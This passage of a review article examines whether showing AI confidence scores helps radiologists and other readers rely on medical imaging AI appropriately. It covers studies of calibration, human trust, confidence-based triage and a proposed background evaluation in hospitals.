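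Neither AuntMinnie nor RT Medical explains how Song and colleagues measured the model's confidence. The measure could have been a stated score, agreement between repeated answers or a token probability, so the odds ratio of 3.82 is not evidence about stated confidence in particular. It also can't be compared directly with the odds ratio of 2.06 for expertise, because the size of an odds ratio depends on the units of the variable.

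The result also doesn't establish that readers used the confidence level. If the model was right more often when it was confident, a reader who accepted every suggestion would also have done better on those cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the displayed confidence themselves.

### Experiments with displayed confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, did this with 200 members of the public. Participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They had to decide whether the AI was right, and learned the answer immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The simulated AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of score for 50 rounds:

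| Displayed confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People shown inflated scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but 19% by the end, because they had learned to require a higher score before accepting an answer. Reversed scores were much harder to learn from. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who saw them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

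This suggests that ordinary overconfidence may do limited harm to experienced users, but the test conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, while many multimodal models have AUROCs near 0.5 on medical images. No group saw scores unrelated to accuracy, which users could not have learned to interpret. In practice, a radiologist may also wait weeks for a biopsy result, or never learn that an answer was wrong.

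Showing an AI's confidence can help people decide when to trust it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice, and only showing the AI's confidence level made people significantly better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Text explanations, visual explanations and feedback on the participants' own confidence had little effect.

However, clinicians don't always respond to the AI's confidence score. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. A well-calibrated score can't prevent errors if readers mainly trust answers that match their own.

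More trust in a model isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of disease on MRI. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The faster reviews would be useful if the physicians saved time on areas the AI had outlined correctly, but the trust scores and times alone don't show whether they missed more mistakes.

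Seeing the model's confidence score can also change people's confidence in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's. This worsened calibration among people who were already overconfident, but less so than the AI. Poorer self-calibration correlated with lower accuracy in the joint decisions (−0.43). A radiologist who sees "fracture, 95" before looking at the wrist may therefore check the model's diagnosis less independently.

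Adding reasons to the score may make this worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but participants were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone. Each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. This reluctance to switch protects people from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice.

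Expertise protects readers from a model's mistakes more reliably. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* covered 300 evaluations of breast images by 20 trainee radiologists. Advanced trainees had 91% lower odds of following a wrong AI estimate than beginners, who have the most to gain from a model's advice. When the AI was wrong, the advanced trainees' median confidence in its estimate was 1, compared with 3 for the beginners.

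### Triage or a human reading of every image

The best evidence for confidence-based triage comes from systems built for one task. The liver system in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reduced the need for radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Its accuracy was comparable to that of transient elastography, a scan that measures liver stiffness. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a system that used the model's uncertainty when choosing which patients to defer to a human. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it deferred 36% of patients, while a system without that information deferred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

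Neither system used a confidence score written by a language model. Where a model does write its own score, the evidence mostly favours having a human read the case. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested MedGemma, before ConRad training, by keeping only the sentences of its chest X-ray reports that it had rated 10 out of 10. The average share supported by the radiologist's report rose only from 42.5% to 44.7%. A hospital that checked only the lower-rated sentences would have left the highest-rated ones unchecked, although most of them were unsupported.

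Legal responsibility for an image also gives a radiologist good reason to read it, even when the model is very confident. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that tools for sorting cases may speed up a radiology queue but can't relieve the clinician of responsibility for what the tools miss.

When an error could do serious harm, the hospital should give the case to whichever reader, human or model, is less likely to make one, so high stakes alone are not enough reason to choose the human. People who read every image with the model's advice on the screen may also be less accurate than they would be alone, as the readers who accepted the sarcoma diagnosis show. Their opinions would be more independent if they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the model's.

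At the illustrative costs, the disagreement is about whether the score can be used to select a group of cases in which the model is right more than 85% of the time. In the newest image results, from Yang, Vrettos and colleagues' October 2026 tests, the more confident half of the answers was 79% to 91% right, depending on the model. Acting on those answers would cost from 21 down to 9 per case, against 15 for a human reading. The tests used scores other than stated confidence, which might do worse.

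A hospital can test whether its own model's confidence is a good basis for sending cases to a human reader without putting patients at risk. It can run the model in the background while radiologists read every case as usual, without seeing the model's answers. Once biopsies and follow-up examinations have established the diagnoses, the hospital can measure how accurate the model was at each confidence score and how accurate the radiologists were on the cases it would have sent to them.
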